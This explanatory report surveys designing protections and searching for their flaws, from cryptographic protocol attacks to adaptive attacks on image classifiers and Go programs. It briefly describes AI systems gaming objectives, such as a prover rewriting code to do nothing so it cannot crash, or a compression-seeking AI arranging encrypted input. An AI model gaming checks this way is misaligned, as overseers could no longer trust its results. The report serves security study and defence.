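# White-hat and black-hat analysis in AI safety: designing protections and searching for their flaws

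## What white-hat and black-hat analysis means

White-hat and black-hat analysis is a way of examining a safety measure by splitting the work into two roles. Someone in the white-hat role designs a protection and argues that it meets a stated goal, while someone in the black-hat role looks, with permission, for a case in which it fails. The practice developed in cryptography and computer security, and some AI safety researchers use it on proposals for keeping AI systems from doing harm.

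The names come from Western films, where heroes wore white hats and villains wore black ones. In computer security, a white-hat hacker usually means someone who breaks into systems legally, with the owner's permission, and a black-hat hacker means someone who does it without permission. In this report, the terms refer to tasks rather than people. White-hat analysis is designing protections, and black-hat analysis is searching for their flaws. A hacker whom a bank hires to break into its network is therefore doing black-hat work, even though it is legal, and one person can do both kinds. Robert Morris and Ken Thompson did both on the password system of Unix, an operating system from Bell Laboratories, in a continuing competition to find new attacks and, at the same time, new ways to resist them.

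Many of the newer protections concern AI agents. An AI agent combines at least one generative AI model, such as a large language model, with "scaffolding", software that gives the model tools for acting on the world. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an agent can create files, take actions on the web or delegate tasks to other agents, with little or no human oversight.

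Some risks to agents come from outsiders, who may corrupt a model's training data or plant hostile text where the model will read it. But the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), also lists models that pursue the wrong objective even though nobody has tampered with them. In that case there may be no human attacker, and a black-hat analyst checks whether the system could satisfy its instructions in a way its designers didn't want.

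### The cycle of design and attack

The designer first states the goal, which is what the protection must prevent or what must always remain true. The designer then writes a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Only then can the designer propose a design and argue that it meets the goal. The black-hat analyst searches the design for a break, which is a demonstrated case within the threat model where the protection fails its goal. If the analyst finds one, the designer repairs or abandons the protection, and the cycle starts again.

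In *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1997) asks designers to write a threat model that states what the system protects, from whom, and for how long. He also asks what motivates the attackers, and whether the system has to prevent an attack or only detect it.

Whether a cipher counts as broken can depend on how long it must keep messages secret. Auguste Kerckhoffs reports in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) that some authorities on military ciphers thought three or four hours of resistance was enough, since orders in the field soon go out of date. Kerckhoffs disagreed. The commander of a besieged town who writes to the army coming to relieve him needs secrecy for much longer, and once the enemy has worked out one message, they can immediately read every later message in the same key. So a cipher that an enemy can solve in five hours is broken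 under Kerckhoffs's threat model and sound under the other, and further study of the cipher wouldn't settle which side is right.

It is harder to give a rule for when to repair a design and when to abandon it. Schneier (1999), in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, imagines an engineer whose first bridge collapses after a day, the second after three days, and the third after two weeks, in its first rainstorm. The fourth has stood for a month, but it probably isn't safe if each new bridge fixes only what made the last one collapse. A reasonable test is whether the break came from the idea itself or from a mistake in carrying it out, since such a mistake can have a local fix.

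Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *AI safety mindset*, last revised in 2017, strongly favours suspicion of the idea. He argues that a strange special case deserves attention even if it will never come up in practice, because it shows that the designer is using the wrong algorithm. His examples are the OpenBSD operating system, whose developers treat any crash as a security flaw, and NASA, whose engineers would fix software that crashed only when seven planets lined up. He grants that this would be a poor use of effort for an ordinary word processor. The standard makes sense where a failure would be catastrophic and there would be no second try.

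### Why the two roles differ in difficulty

An engineer who builds an ordinary bridge has to find one design that stands up. A designer facing an attacker has to find one design such that every attack within the threat model fails. The attacker, given that design, has to find one attack that works. In logical notation, with *D* for a design and *A* for an attack:

- the designer needs: ∃*D* ∀*A*, *D* withstands *A*
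- the attacker needs, for the *D* in use: ∃*A*, *D* fails against *A*

Yudkowsky draws the same comparison using a metaphor from the branch of logic that ranks statements by how "there exists" and "for all" alternate in them. The designer's task has an extra "for all", which makes it harder to complete and makes success harder to recognise. An attacker can demonstrate a working attack, but a designer whose system has survived every attack so far has only a probabilistic argument about the attacks nobody has tried.

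To illustrate the first difficulty, suppose a system has 100 places where a flaw could be, and its designers have a 99 percent chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. The chance that they get all 100 right is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. Even these very good designers will therefore leave at least one flaw for an attacker to find about 63 percent of the time.

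Defenders can still succeed. Schneier says the odds favour the attacker, but he also points out that many criminals are opportunists, and against them a system often only has to be more secure than the next one. Encryption that can't stop a thief from going through one person's rubbish can still stop anyone from harvesting a whole country's private data, because nobody can search that much rubbish. How much the attacker's advantage matters depends on the threat model, especially on whether the attacker needs only one success.

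### A password checker with a correct proof

In an example by Yudkowsky, told as a conversation between a builder and a cryptographer, the builder works carefully but proves the wrong thing. A program guards a dangerous action with a password. It compares each guess with the stored password. If they match, it replies "Yep" and performs the action. Otherwise, it replies "Nope". The builder proves mathematically that the program can't perform the action without receiving the password, and that it can only reply with those two words, so no input can make it print the password.

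The builder then inspects the chip under a microscope, puts the machine in a fortress behind a door with 12 keys, and generates a 20-character password with a quantum random number generator. Only one person knows the password, and that person has bodyguards around the clock.

An attacker can learn about the password from how long the program takes to reply "Nope". The program compares the guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so a guess with the right first character fails very slightly later than one with the wrong first character. By measuring these delays, the attacker can work out the first character, then the next, and so on to the end. Security researchers call this kind of leak a side channel. As the blog Educated Guesswork explains, the attacker in general can't see the secret directly but can observe some computation on it and learn from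 that.

Suppose the password has 20 lower-case letters. There are 26²⁰ such passwords, or about 2 × 10²⁸, and the builder is relying on nobody being able to try them all. With the leak, the attacker has to test at most 26 × 20 = 520 beginnings. Network delays blur the measurements, so the attacker has to repeat each test. But repeating every test a million times would still take only 520 million guesses, and the builder set no limit on how fast anyone could guess.

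What had the builder proved, then? Write *s* for the stored password and *g* for a guess.

- **Proved:** for every *g* and *s*, the reply is "Yep" or "Nope", and the program performs the action only if *g* = *s*.
- **Needed:** for every guess *g*, and any two passwords *s* and *s′* that both differ from *g*, everything an outsider can observe is the same whether the machine holds *s* or *s′*.

"Everything an outsider can observe" includes the wording of the reply, its timing and the power the processor draws. The builder's proof is correct, but it covers only what the program can print, and the password is secret only if nothing an outsider can observe varies with it.

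The fix is to make the reply take the same time for every wrong guess. Limiting the rate of guesses and storing the password only in scrambled form would have made the leak harder to exploit, but would not have closed it. The fortress did not help, and the cryptographer compares it to a gate a hundred metres high in the middle of a desert, which any visitor can walk around.

Similar attacks have worked in real life, though the builder in the story can't believe that this one would. Tenex, an early operating system, stored passwords unscrambled and compared them one character at a time. The lecture notes for *CSE 127*, a university course, use it as an example of an especially strong timing signal. Yudkowsky adds the example of some old Unix servers, which ran a slow password calculation only when the login name was real, so outsiders could tell from the delay which names existed.

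### What the attacker knows, and what the designer can't see

The attack on the password checker is much easier for someone who knows that the program compares one character at a time. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, cryptographers assume that the attacker knows the design, so they make security depend only on keeping the key secret.

Kerckhoffs required that a military cipher system be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble. He objected to relying on the secrecy of the tables, code books and machines, not the secrecy of the key, because an army has to give this equipment to many people and the enemy could capture a copy in any engagement, even if every clerk is loyal. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, draws the more general lesson that any secret is a place where a system can break, so designers should have few secrets and make them easy to replace.

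Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) gives two reasons to assume that attackers know the design, even though real attackers often don't. First, keeping the design secret adds less protection than it seems to, because it works like a bit of extra key. If the enemy can't tell which of three ciphers is in use, and each has the same number of keys, the enemy has three times as many possibilities to consider, whereas one more random letter in the key would multiply them by 26. Second, Shannon calls the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run because someone will eventually discover the system.

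The argument for a protection has to hold up even if the design gets out, though the designer doesn't have to publish it. A black-hat analyst should normally have the design to work from. This makes it possible to attempt an adaptive attack, which is one designed or tuned against that particular protection.

The other standing piece of advice, for designers, is Schneier's 2006 warning that "anyone can invent a security system that he himself cannot break." Cory Doctorow had already named the idea after him, but *Schneier's Law* traces it back at least to Charles Babbage, who remarked in 1864 on how many people with a little knowledge of ciphers felt sure they could make an unbreakable one. Schneier is less concerned with overconfidence than with people who try to break their own design, fail, and count the failure as evidence that it's secure, when it's mostly evidence of how good they are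 at breaking things. Phil Zimmermann, who later wrote the encryption program PGP, devised a cipher in college that he thought no intelligence agency could crack. Years later he found the same cipher in introductory textbooks, as a homework exercise in codebreaking.

According to Yudkowsky, besides lacking skill, people are reluctant to search hard for flaws in something they have made, and they tend to imagine an attacker who looks at the scrambled text and gives up. His AI example is the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's suggestion that an AI aiming to get better at compressing its sensory data would take up science and art. Both would help it compress, but the AI could do far better by arranging to receive a stream of encrypted zeros, which looks like noise, and then the key, which would let it compress the whole stream to almost nothing. Spotting this requires no special mathematics,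 but someone has to ask what would score highest instead of asking, as the designer did, whether science and art would score well.

Schneier concludes that a design needs years of analysis by other people, and that a designer's assurance counts for little without a record of breaking things. Yudkowsky agrees about outside scrutiny but thinks researchers can't wait for it and must first learn to break their own ideas. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, uses a method that alternates between designing and searching for flaws, under the names builder and breaker.

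### Quality testing, penetration testing and red teaming

Ordinary quality testing checks that a product does what it should. Schneier notes that printing a page shows that a word processor's print function works, but opening a safe with the right combination doesn't show whether it would keep out a safecracker. Testing for accidental faults is closer to security testing, but accidental faults aren't targeted. In *Security in the Real World*, Schneier describes an adversary who repeatedly makes "exactly the wrong thing fail at exactly the wrong time". A fault that would occur by chance once in a billion uses may be negligible to a quality tester, but it is enough for an attacker to exploit.

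Penetration testing is one form of black-hat work, since it involves an attacker's point of view. Three of the seven definitions in NIST's *penetration testing* entry describe assessors who try to get around a system's security features while working under set constraints. But a penetration test needs a working system, and black-hat analysis doesn't. An analyst could have found the flaw in the password checker on paper, before anyone bought the fortress. A black-hat analyst can also look for mistakes in the statement of the goal, which penetration testers will usually miss if they take the goal as given.

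NIST defines a red team as a group of people authorised to imitate a possible adversary's attacks on an organisation, partly to show the defenders what works. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the colour to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. They argue that red teams originally challenged the assumptions behind a plan from the start, and that in AI the practice has narrowed to looking for flaws in models that companies have already built. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* partly supports this argument. It defines red-teaming broadly, as a search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse, but adds that AI red teams often look for inputs that make a model misbehave.

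Black-hat analysis of a proposal that exists only on paper is closer to the older practice. Majumdar and colleagues would still object to it, because they don't think a red team should aim to break things. They would rather have it work with the designers on what the designers did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in real conditions.

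## Stating the claim, the attacker and the proof

A black-hat analyst can't show that a design fails unless its designer has said exactly what it should achieve and against which attackers. For example, a researcher found an attack on the Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol seventeen years after it was published, and one of its designers could still reasonably reply that the protocol did what he had promised.

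### The protocol, message by message

A protocol, in this sense, is a fixed sequence of messages that two parties exchange over a network. Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published theirs in 1978. Its goal is mutual authentication, which means each party should end up sure who the other is, even if someone else is reading and tampering with their messages.

The protocol relies on public-key encryption. Each participant has a pair of matching keys. Anyone can look up Bob's public key and use it to encrypt a message, but only Bob has the secret key that decrypts it.

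It also uses nonces, which are random numbers that a participant generates for a single run of the protocol. Lawrence Paulson, in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, illustrates their purpose with car key fobs. The first fobs sent the same secret code every time, so a thief could record the signal and play it back later. In a safer design, the car generates a new random number, encrypts it with a key that it shares with the fob, and unlocks only if the fob sends the number back. Replaying an earlier reply fails because it contains an old number.

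The full protocol has seven messages, but Alice and Bob use four of them only to fetch each other's public keys from a server. If they already have these keys, three messages remain. *Na* is Alice's nonce and *Nb* is Bob's.

1. Alice → Bob: {*Na*, Alice}, encrypted with Bob's public key
2. Bob → Alice: {*Na*, *Nb*}, encrypted with Alice's public key
3. Alice → Bob: {*Nb*}, encrypted with Bob's public key

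When Alice gets *Na* back in message 2, she concludes that she has reached Bob, since only he could have decrypted message 1. Bob likewise concludes that he has reached Alice when he gets *Nb* back in message 3, since only she could have decrypted message 2.

### Lowe's attack

Gavin Lowe first reported an attack in 1995. It needs a dishonest participant, here called Charlie, who is a registered user with keys of his own. The attack starts when Alice chooses to contact him. Charlie then runs a second session with Bob at the same time, as Gavin Lowe, in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, sets out:

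| Step | Session | From and to | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice and Charlie | Alice → Charlie | {*Na*, Alice}, for Charlie |
| 2 | "Alice" and Bob | Charlie, posing as Alice → Bob | {*Na*, Alice}, for Bob |
| 3 | "Alice" and Bob | Bob → Alice, but Charlie intercepts it | {*Na*, *Nb*}, for Alice |
| 4 | Alice and Charlie | Charlie → Alice | the message from step 3, unopened |
| 5 | Alice and Charlie | Alice → Charlie | {*Nb*}, for Charlie |
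| 6 | "Alice" and Bob | Charlie, posing as Alice → Bob | {*Nb*}, for Bob |

Charlie can't read Bob's reply in step 3, because Bob encrypted it for Alice. But it looks exactly like the reply Alice expects from Charlie, with her own nonce and a new one. So she decrypts it and sends *Nb* to Charlie, as the protocol requires. Bob now believes that Alice has opened a session with him, though she has never contacted him. Charlie hasn't broken any encryption, and Alice and Bob have both followed the protocol correctly.

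The harm depends on what Alice and Bob do next. In 1989 Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham suggested that the participants could keep using the two nonces to prove their identity in later messages. Catherine Meadows points out in *Analyzing the Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol* that Charlie, who knows both nonces, could then pose as Alice for the rest of the session, though he couldn't read what Bob sent her. The 1978 paper had suggested proving identity in later messages with digital signatures, which would stop Charlie from sending anything more in Alice's name, but Bob would still be wrong about who had contacted him.

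### Why an earlier proof had passed the protocol

Burrows, Abadi and Needham had also given a proof that the protocol was correct, using a logic they had designed for reasoning about authentication. According to Meadows, that logic assumes that participants don't divulge secrets. Under that assumption, once Alice has sent *Na* to someone, only the two of them know it. Charlie breaks the assumption in step 2 by passing Alice's nonce on to Bob, which later tricks Alice into giving away Bob's nonce.

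Lowe calls the 1989 proof incorrect. It might be fairer to call it a proof about a network whose registered users are all honest.

Needham was "jolly annoyed" by the attack, according to Paulson, who knew him. The 1978 paper described its attacker as someone with a computer on every communication path who can copy, alter, replay and forge messages. That attacker isn't a registered user, and the paper offers authentication only to participants "that choose to communicate securely". Charlie doesn't fit this description, so his attack isn't a break under the paper's own threat model. Five years later, Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao published the model that has since become standard. Its attacker controls the network and may also be an ordinary participant, so Charlie's attack counts as a break under that model.

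Needham had a point about what the paper claimed. But people who use a protocol among strangers need the stronger guarantee, because a large network will have some dishonest users and Alice can't tell in advance who they are. Paulson says the paper stated its assumptions and almost nobody seems to have noticed. For 17 years, anyone who used the protocol in an open network relied on a guarantee its designers hadn't made.

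### The repair and the model checker

Lowe's repair has Bob add his own name to message 2, which becomes {*Na*, *Nb*, Bob}, encrypted for Alice. If Charlie forwards this to Alice in step 4, she finds Bob's name where she expects Charlie's, and stops. Charlie can't change the name because he can't decrypt the message.

Blocking one attack doesn't rule out others, so Lowe tested both versions with a model checker called FDR. A model checker is a program that works through the sequences of events that a finite model of a system allows, looking for one that violates a stated requirement. Lowe had two requirements:

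- Alice accepts a session with Bob only if Bob has taken part in a matching run with her.
- Bob accepts a session with Alice only if Alice has started a matching run with him.

The original protocol met the first requirement and failed the second, and FDR returned the sequence of events in the table above.

Lowe told the program, FDR, what an intruder can do, without having to describe the attack. The intruder can overhear and intercept any message, decrypt anything encrypted with his own public key, write new messages using nonces he knows, and replay encrypted parts he can't read. He is also a user of the network, so other people may start sessions with him. The 1989 logic did not allow for a dishonest user, and once the model included one, a mechanical search was enough to find the flaw. When Lowe ran FDR on the repaired protocol, it found no attack. The tests typically took less than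 two minutes.

### From a small system to one of any size

The model checker FDR had found no attack on the repaired protocol, but it had checked only a very small system, with one initiator, one responder and a single nonce each. In a larger system, the intruder might combine information from several sessions. As Meadows notes, a model checker alone can't rule this out, because it can't examine an unlimited number of sessions. Lowe therefore proved by hand that if there were an attack on a system of any size, there would also be one on the small system. Since FDR had found none there, larger systems have none either, within the assumptions of the model.

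The proof begins by fixing what the intruder can produce from the messages he has seen. Write {*m*}*k* for message *m* encrypted with key *k*. The intruder can produce:

- any message he has already seen
- two messages joined together, if he has both, and either half of a joined message
- {*m*}*k*, if he has *m* and *k*
- *m*, if he has {*m*}*k* and the key that reverses *k*

Suppose Charlie wants to pose as Alice to Bob. He has to return *Nb*, which Bob has sent encrypted for Alice, and none of the rules lets Charlie decrypt that message. Lowe proves that Charlie's only option is to replay the encrypted part as message 2 of another session and learn what he needs from a later message in that session. The other session has to involve Alice, since only she can decrypt the message. Because the message now contains Bob's name, Alice must believe that she is talking to Bob, so she really has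 started a session with him, as he believes. Without the name, this last step fails, because Alice might think she was talking to Charlie.

If Charlie instead poses as Bob to Alice, similar reasoning shows that any attack would need only two sessions, and FDR would have found it in the small system. Lowe also shows that several intruders working together are no stronger than one. Their attack still works if all their names, keys and nonces are replaced with those of a single intruder, provided that honest participants' behaviour doesn't depend on the particular values of other people's nonces.

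### How a correct proof can mislead

Lowe states that his proof assumes the intruder can't guess keys, secret keys stay secret, and nobody can alter an encrypted message without decrypting it. The last assumption can fail in practice. Under cipher block chaining, a method of encrypting a long message in linked blocks, an intruder can sometimes cut one encrypted message into two shorter ones that are still validly encrypted. That would add a rule to the list above, and Lowe says his proof doesn't hold in that case.

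Meadows found another attack on the original protocol by dropping a different assumption, that participants can always tell a name from a nonce. The intruder takes Bob's reply, which contains two nonces, and sends it to Alice as the opening message of a new session. She mistakes *Nb* for the name of the person contacting her and asks the key server for that person's public key. Her request isn't encrypted, so the intruder reads *Nb* from the network.

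Paulson scorns many attacks of this sort. In real software each field has a fixed width, and he has seen published "attacks" that fit two nonces into the space for one. He blames a research community that rewards new attacks whether or not they could happen. Meadows defends such attacks because they at least show where careful formatting is vital. An analyst can settle any particular case by checking whether the actual software would accept the malformed message.

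A proof can be free of errors and still mislead because its goal is wrong, it assumes too weak an attacker, or its model leaves out part of the real system. The password checker's builder chose the wrong goal, since he proved what the program could print and ignored its timing. The 1989 proof assumed too weak an attacker.

Paulson offers one of his own proofs as an example of a model that left something out. He had verified a protocol that let a group of any size authenticate one another. To get around American export controls, its designers had avoided ordinary encryption and instead combined the secret values with random-looking numbers using a simple operation called exclusive-or. Paulson had no way to reason about exclusive-or and thought it a silly detail, so he verified a version that used encryption instead. The real version was completely insecure, because any participant who cheated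 could obtain all the session keys handed out in that run.

Some threats will never appear in a model of a protocol. Robert Morris, who worked on the Unix password system and later at the US National Security Agency, told Paulson in 1997 never to forget "burglary, bribery and blackmail". Paulson regards these as irrelevant to cryptographic protocols, which is fair as a description of the field, but the system's owner still has to deal with them.

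### Attacking TLS 1.3 before its release

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that protects most connections to websites. Researchers typically found flaws in its earlier versions after release, so engineers had to patch software already in use. The Internet Engineering Task Force published version 1.3 in 2018, after its working group had encouraged researchers to analyse the drafts.

In 2016, Cas Cremers, Marko Horvat, Sam Scott and Thyla van der Merwe analysed draft 10 of TLS 1.3 with Tamarin, a tool that can prove properties of a protocol or find attacks on it. They proved that the draft met the goals they had set out. Then they added to their model a feature that the working group was considering, which would let a server ask a client to prove its identity after the connection was running. With that feature added, they found an attack on resumed sessions, which reuse a secret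 from an earlier connection.

The attack closely resembles Lowe's. A client connects to a dishonest server, which opens its own connection to an honest server. The client proves its identity by signing a record of the messages so far, and the dishonest server could make that record identical in both connections. It could then forward the client's signature to the honest server and pose as the client. Draft 11 added the server's "Finished" message to the signed record. The value of that message depends on the connection's secret keys, so the two records would no longer match. Like the addition of Bob's name to message 2, this repair ties a message to its session.

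The feature was still a proposal, so the working group could fix the flaw by editing a document, before anyone had to update a browser or a server.

### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Software that implements a secure protocol can still be insecure. Paulson proved an abstract version of TLS correct, but programmers have still written many broken implementations of TLS. Researchers can also prove properties of the code itself, but this used to be extremely laborious. The core of the seL4 operating system took about two person-years to build and another 20 to verify.

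AI has greatly reduced the effort such proofs take. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

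To decide what to prove about each library, the two organisations used tests that the libraries' developers had already written for fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Each test comes with a harness, a short program that passes the input to the library. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system turns a harness into a proof. It first compiles the harness and library into one program, with added checks that turn memory errors into crashes. It then automatically generates a precise statement that this program never crashes. Claude writes a proof, and a separate program, the Rocq proof checker, accepts or rejects it.

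The statement has roughly this form:

- for every input *x* smaller than 64 megabytes, and every response *e* that the modelled operating system could give, the program run on *x* and *e* ends normally, with no memory error and no failed check

Fuzzing can only try some of these inputs, while the proof covers all of them. The system found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing would be unlikely to reach. When Claude found a bug, it patched the library, so the proof applies to the patched version. An AI could easily cheat here by rewriting the program so that it does nothing and can't crash. Anthropic and Theorem discouraged this by penalising patches, rewarding proofs of which inputs a patch affects, and auditing every patch.

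People have to trust the statement being proved, the models of the processor and operating system, the proof checker, and the computer it runs on. They don't have to trust Claude or read its proofs, which typically run to about 600,000 lines. The models cover only programs that do one thing at a time on RISC-V processors. Most laptops and phones use other processors, so the proofs don't directly cover the versions of these libraries that most people run.

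Lim and colleagues object mainly to the statement being proved. They wrote a small example library that lets a program open a stream of data, read from it in pieces, and close it. Its harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it, and it's possible to prove that this never crashes. But the library has a bug: it checks the size of each read against the length of the whole stream instead of what is left. If a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream, then asks for another 40, the library reads 16 bytes past the end. The proof doesn't cover a second read, even though reading twice is ordinary use.

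Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the libraries with published proofs and found that, on average, the harnesses called only 22.1 percent of the functions that a library offers to other programs. For cJSON, which reads a common data format, the figure was 6.5 percent. These figures probably understate how much code the proofs cover, since a function that the harness doesn't call directly may still run when another function calls it. But even a harness that calls every function may call them in only one order.

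Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that turn the input into an arbitrary sequence of permitted calls, so that a proof would cover every program that uses the library correctly. Their harnesses call 89.3 percent of the functions on average, and ordinary testing with them has already found new bugs, but the team hasn't proved anything with them yet. The proofs would be harder because the library's state carries over from each call to the next, and the prover has to find a property that holds after any number of calls.

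Even a complete proof that a library never crashes would miss many security flaws, because a program can let the wrong person in without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs, in which software violates the unwritten rules for how it should behave, and notes that they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Some harnesses also check other properties, such as whether compressing and then decompressing a file returns the original, and in those cases the proof covers those properties too.

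A Google project from November 2026, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), came much closer to what Needham and Schroeder wanted. The paper reports machine-checked proofs about libsignal, the reference software for the Signal messaging protocol. The goals included authentication and forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read older messages. The proofs apply to the unmodified machine code, so they close much of the gap that Paulson's proof left. They run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. That is far less to check, but it could still contain a mistake like the one in the 1989 proof.

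Once a proof exists, a black-hat analyst should examine those trusted parts. *Keel*, a 2026 paper, describes a program that checks safety proofs inside an operating system and has a proof of its own. Its developers still fuzzed it, running it on about 64 million altered inputs alongside an older checker that does the same job. "Fuzzing cannot add to a proof," *Keel* (2026) explains, "but it tests what the proof trusts", such as the assumption that the compiled program behaves on a real machine as it does in the model. The older checker had five bugs that the fuzzing could find, two of which no other method had caught. Keel itself never crashed, hung or leaked memory.

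## Attackers who adapt to the defence

Designers of machine-learning defences rarely have proofs like those for software libraries, so they mostly rely on tests as evidence that a defence works. The strength of that evidence depends on who chose the attacks and when they chose them.

In a static test, researchers run a fixed set of attacks that were not designed for the defence being tested. This takes few resources and lets them compare many defences on equal terms. An adaptive attack is tuned to one particular defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) add that the attack has to come after the design is final, and that any later change to the design requires a new attack.

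### The worst case and the average

Write *L*(*d*, *a*) for the loss when an attacker uses attack *a* against design *d*. A designer who expects an adaptive attacker wants the design that achieves:

- min over *d* of [ max over *a* of *L*(*d*, *a*) ]

In words, find the most harmful attack on each design, then pick the design for which that harm is smallest. Suppose the loss is the attack success rate in percent, and there are three designs and three attacks, with these invented figures:

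| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 2 | 1 | 87 | 30 | 87 |
| Design B | 30 | 35 | 40 | 35 | 40 |
| Design C | 50 | 45 | 55 | 50 | 55 |

Design A has the best average but the worst maximum. B is the best choice under the formula. A looks almost perfect in a static test that contains only the first two attacks, but an attacker who knows that A is in use will choose attack 3. The average would be the right measure if attacks arrived at random in equal numbers, as accidental faults might.

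Even the last column can make a defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker may use a different attack in each case. The three attacks on B succeed in 30, 35 and 40 percent of cases. If those are mostly different cases, an attacker who picks the best attack for each one could succeed in every case. Athalye and colleagues therefore suggest scoring each case by the attack that works best against it.

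A real tester also can't list every possible attack, so the highest success rate they find may be well below the true maximum. For this reason, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to such tests, treats the result of an adaptive attack as an upper bound on the defence's robustness.

### Broken defences for image classifiers

Machine-learning researchers learned most of this between 2017 and 2020 by studying programs that label pictures. An adversarial example is an input that the program labels wrongly even though it is very close to a natural one. A common definition of "very close" let the attacker change each colour value by at most about 3 percent of its range, which people generally can't see.

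Attackers usually found these examples by using the gradient, which measures how much the program's error would grow if each pixel changed slightly. They changed every pixel a little in the direction that increased the error, measured again, and repeated. A defence can hide the gradient without removing the misleading pictures. For example, if the program first rounds off the pixel values, a tiny change has no effect, so the gradient is zero and can't guide the attacker. But an attacker who can estimate in some other way which changes increase the error will still find the misleading pictures.

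Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods of detecting adversarial examples against three kinds of attacker. The first didn't know about the detector, the second knew how it had been trained but had no access to it, and the third knew everything about it. Six of the ten methods did much worse than their designers believed even against the first attacker. Against the third, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures. One detector for handwritten digits caught 98.5 percent of attacks by an attacker who didn't know about it, but an attacker who did know succeeded every time and had to alter the pictures only about 10 percent more.

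A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading conference, all meant to withstand an attacker with full access. Seven relied on hiding the gradient. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, staying within the original threat models. In one case, accuracy under attack fell from over 60 percent to zero.

The designers could have noticed the problem themselves. An attacker who can see inside a program should do at least as well as one who can't, so if the attacker who can't see inside does better, the gradient is probably a poor guide for the attack. Likewise, an attacker who may change a picture without limit should always succeed, so if the attack sometimes fails in tests, something is wrong with it.

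The best of the nine held up. It used adversarial training, which means making new adversarial examples against the program throughout its training and teaching it to label them correctly. This applies the worst-case formula directly: the designer looks for the settings *θ* that achieve

- min over *θ* of the average, over all training pictures *x*, of [ max over permitted changes *δ* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*) ]

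A program trained this way still labelled 47 percent of pictures correctly under attack. That was a real gain, though good programs got about 95 percent right on unaltered pictures.

Almost no designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke all thirteen defences they chose. The designers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without considering how to change it for their own.

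Tramèr and colleagues had expected one of the thirteen defences to withstand their attacks. It had a separate detector for each kind of object, and its designers had tested it with an attack that tried to fool many detectors at once, although a real attacker needs to fool only one. When the researchers targeted a single detector, accuracy under attack dropped from 30 percent to 11 percent. Accuracy for a second version of the defence fell only from 55 to 37 percent, so a "broken" defence may still offer some protection, though less than its designers claimed.

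Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) makes a better case for standard tests. Its fixed set of four attacks, with no tuning, lowered almost all the published robustness figures for 35 defences. A good standard test can evidently expose many poor evaluations, but a defence that passes it still has to withstand an attacker who has read its design.

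Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three re-evaluations, from 2017, 2018 and 2020. I don't think his talent explains much of the results, because the designers mostly conceded.

 

In the thirteen cases from 2020, twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other didn't answer the researchers' first message. Carlini (2024), in *yet another broken defense*, describes a longer exchange, in which he told a team that changing a single line of their test code reduced their defence's accuracy to zero. The team added a new component, Carlini broke it by changing one more line, and they started on another fix.

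### Attempts to defend a Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Go seems like an easier setting for building a robust system, because the best programs play far better than any human and an attacker can only make legal moves.

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes two attackers trained against the Go program KataGo. The first got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. The researchers blocked this with a hard-coded rule and trained a second attacker, which exploited KataGo's misjudgement of large groups of stones that form a loop. The second attacker won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although it lost to human amateurs.

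*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already tried the first, which was to train the program on positions from the loop attack. This cut the original attacker's win rate to zero. But when the researchers trained that attacker further against the defended program, using 8 percent as much computing power as the defence had, the attacker's win rate rose to 92 percent.

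KataGo did better when it searched more before each move. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, one new attacker won 65 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, and 27 percent when it used 65,536. KataGo's developer then added positions from the new attacks to its training, and the researchers trained another attacker, which won 56 percent of games at the higher search setting.

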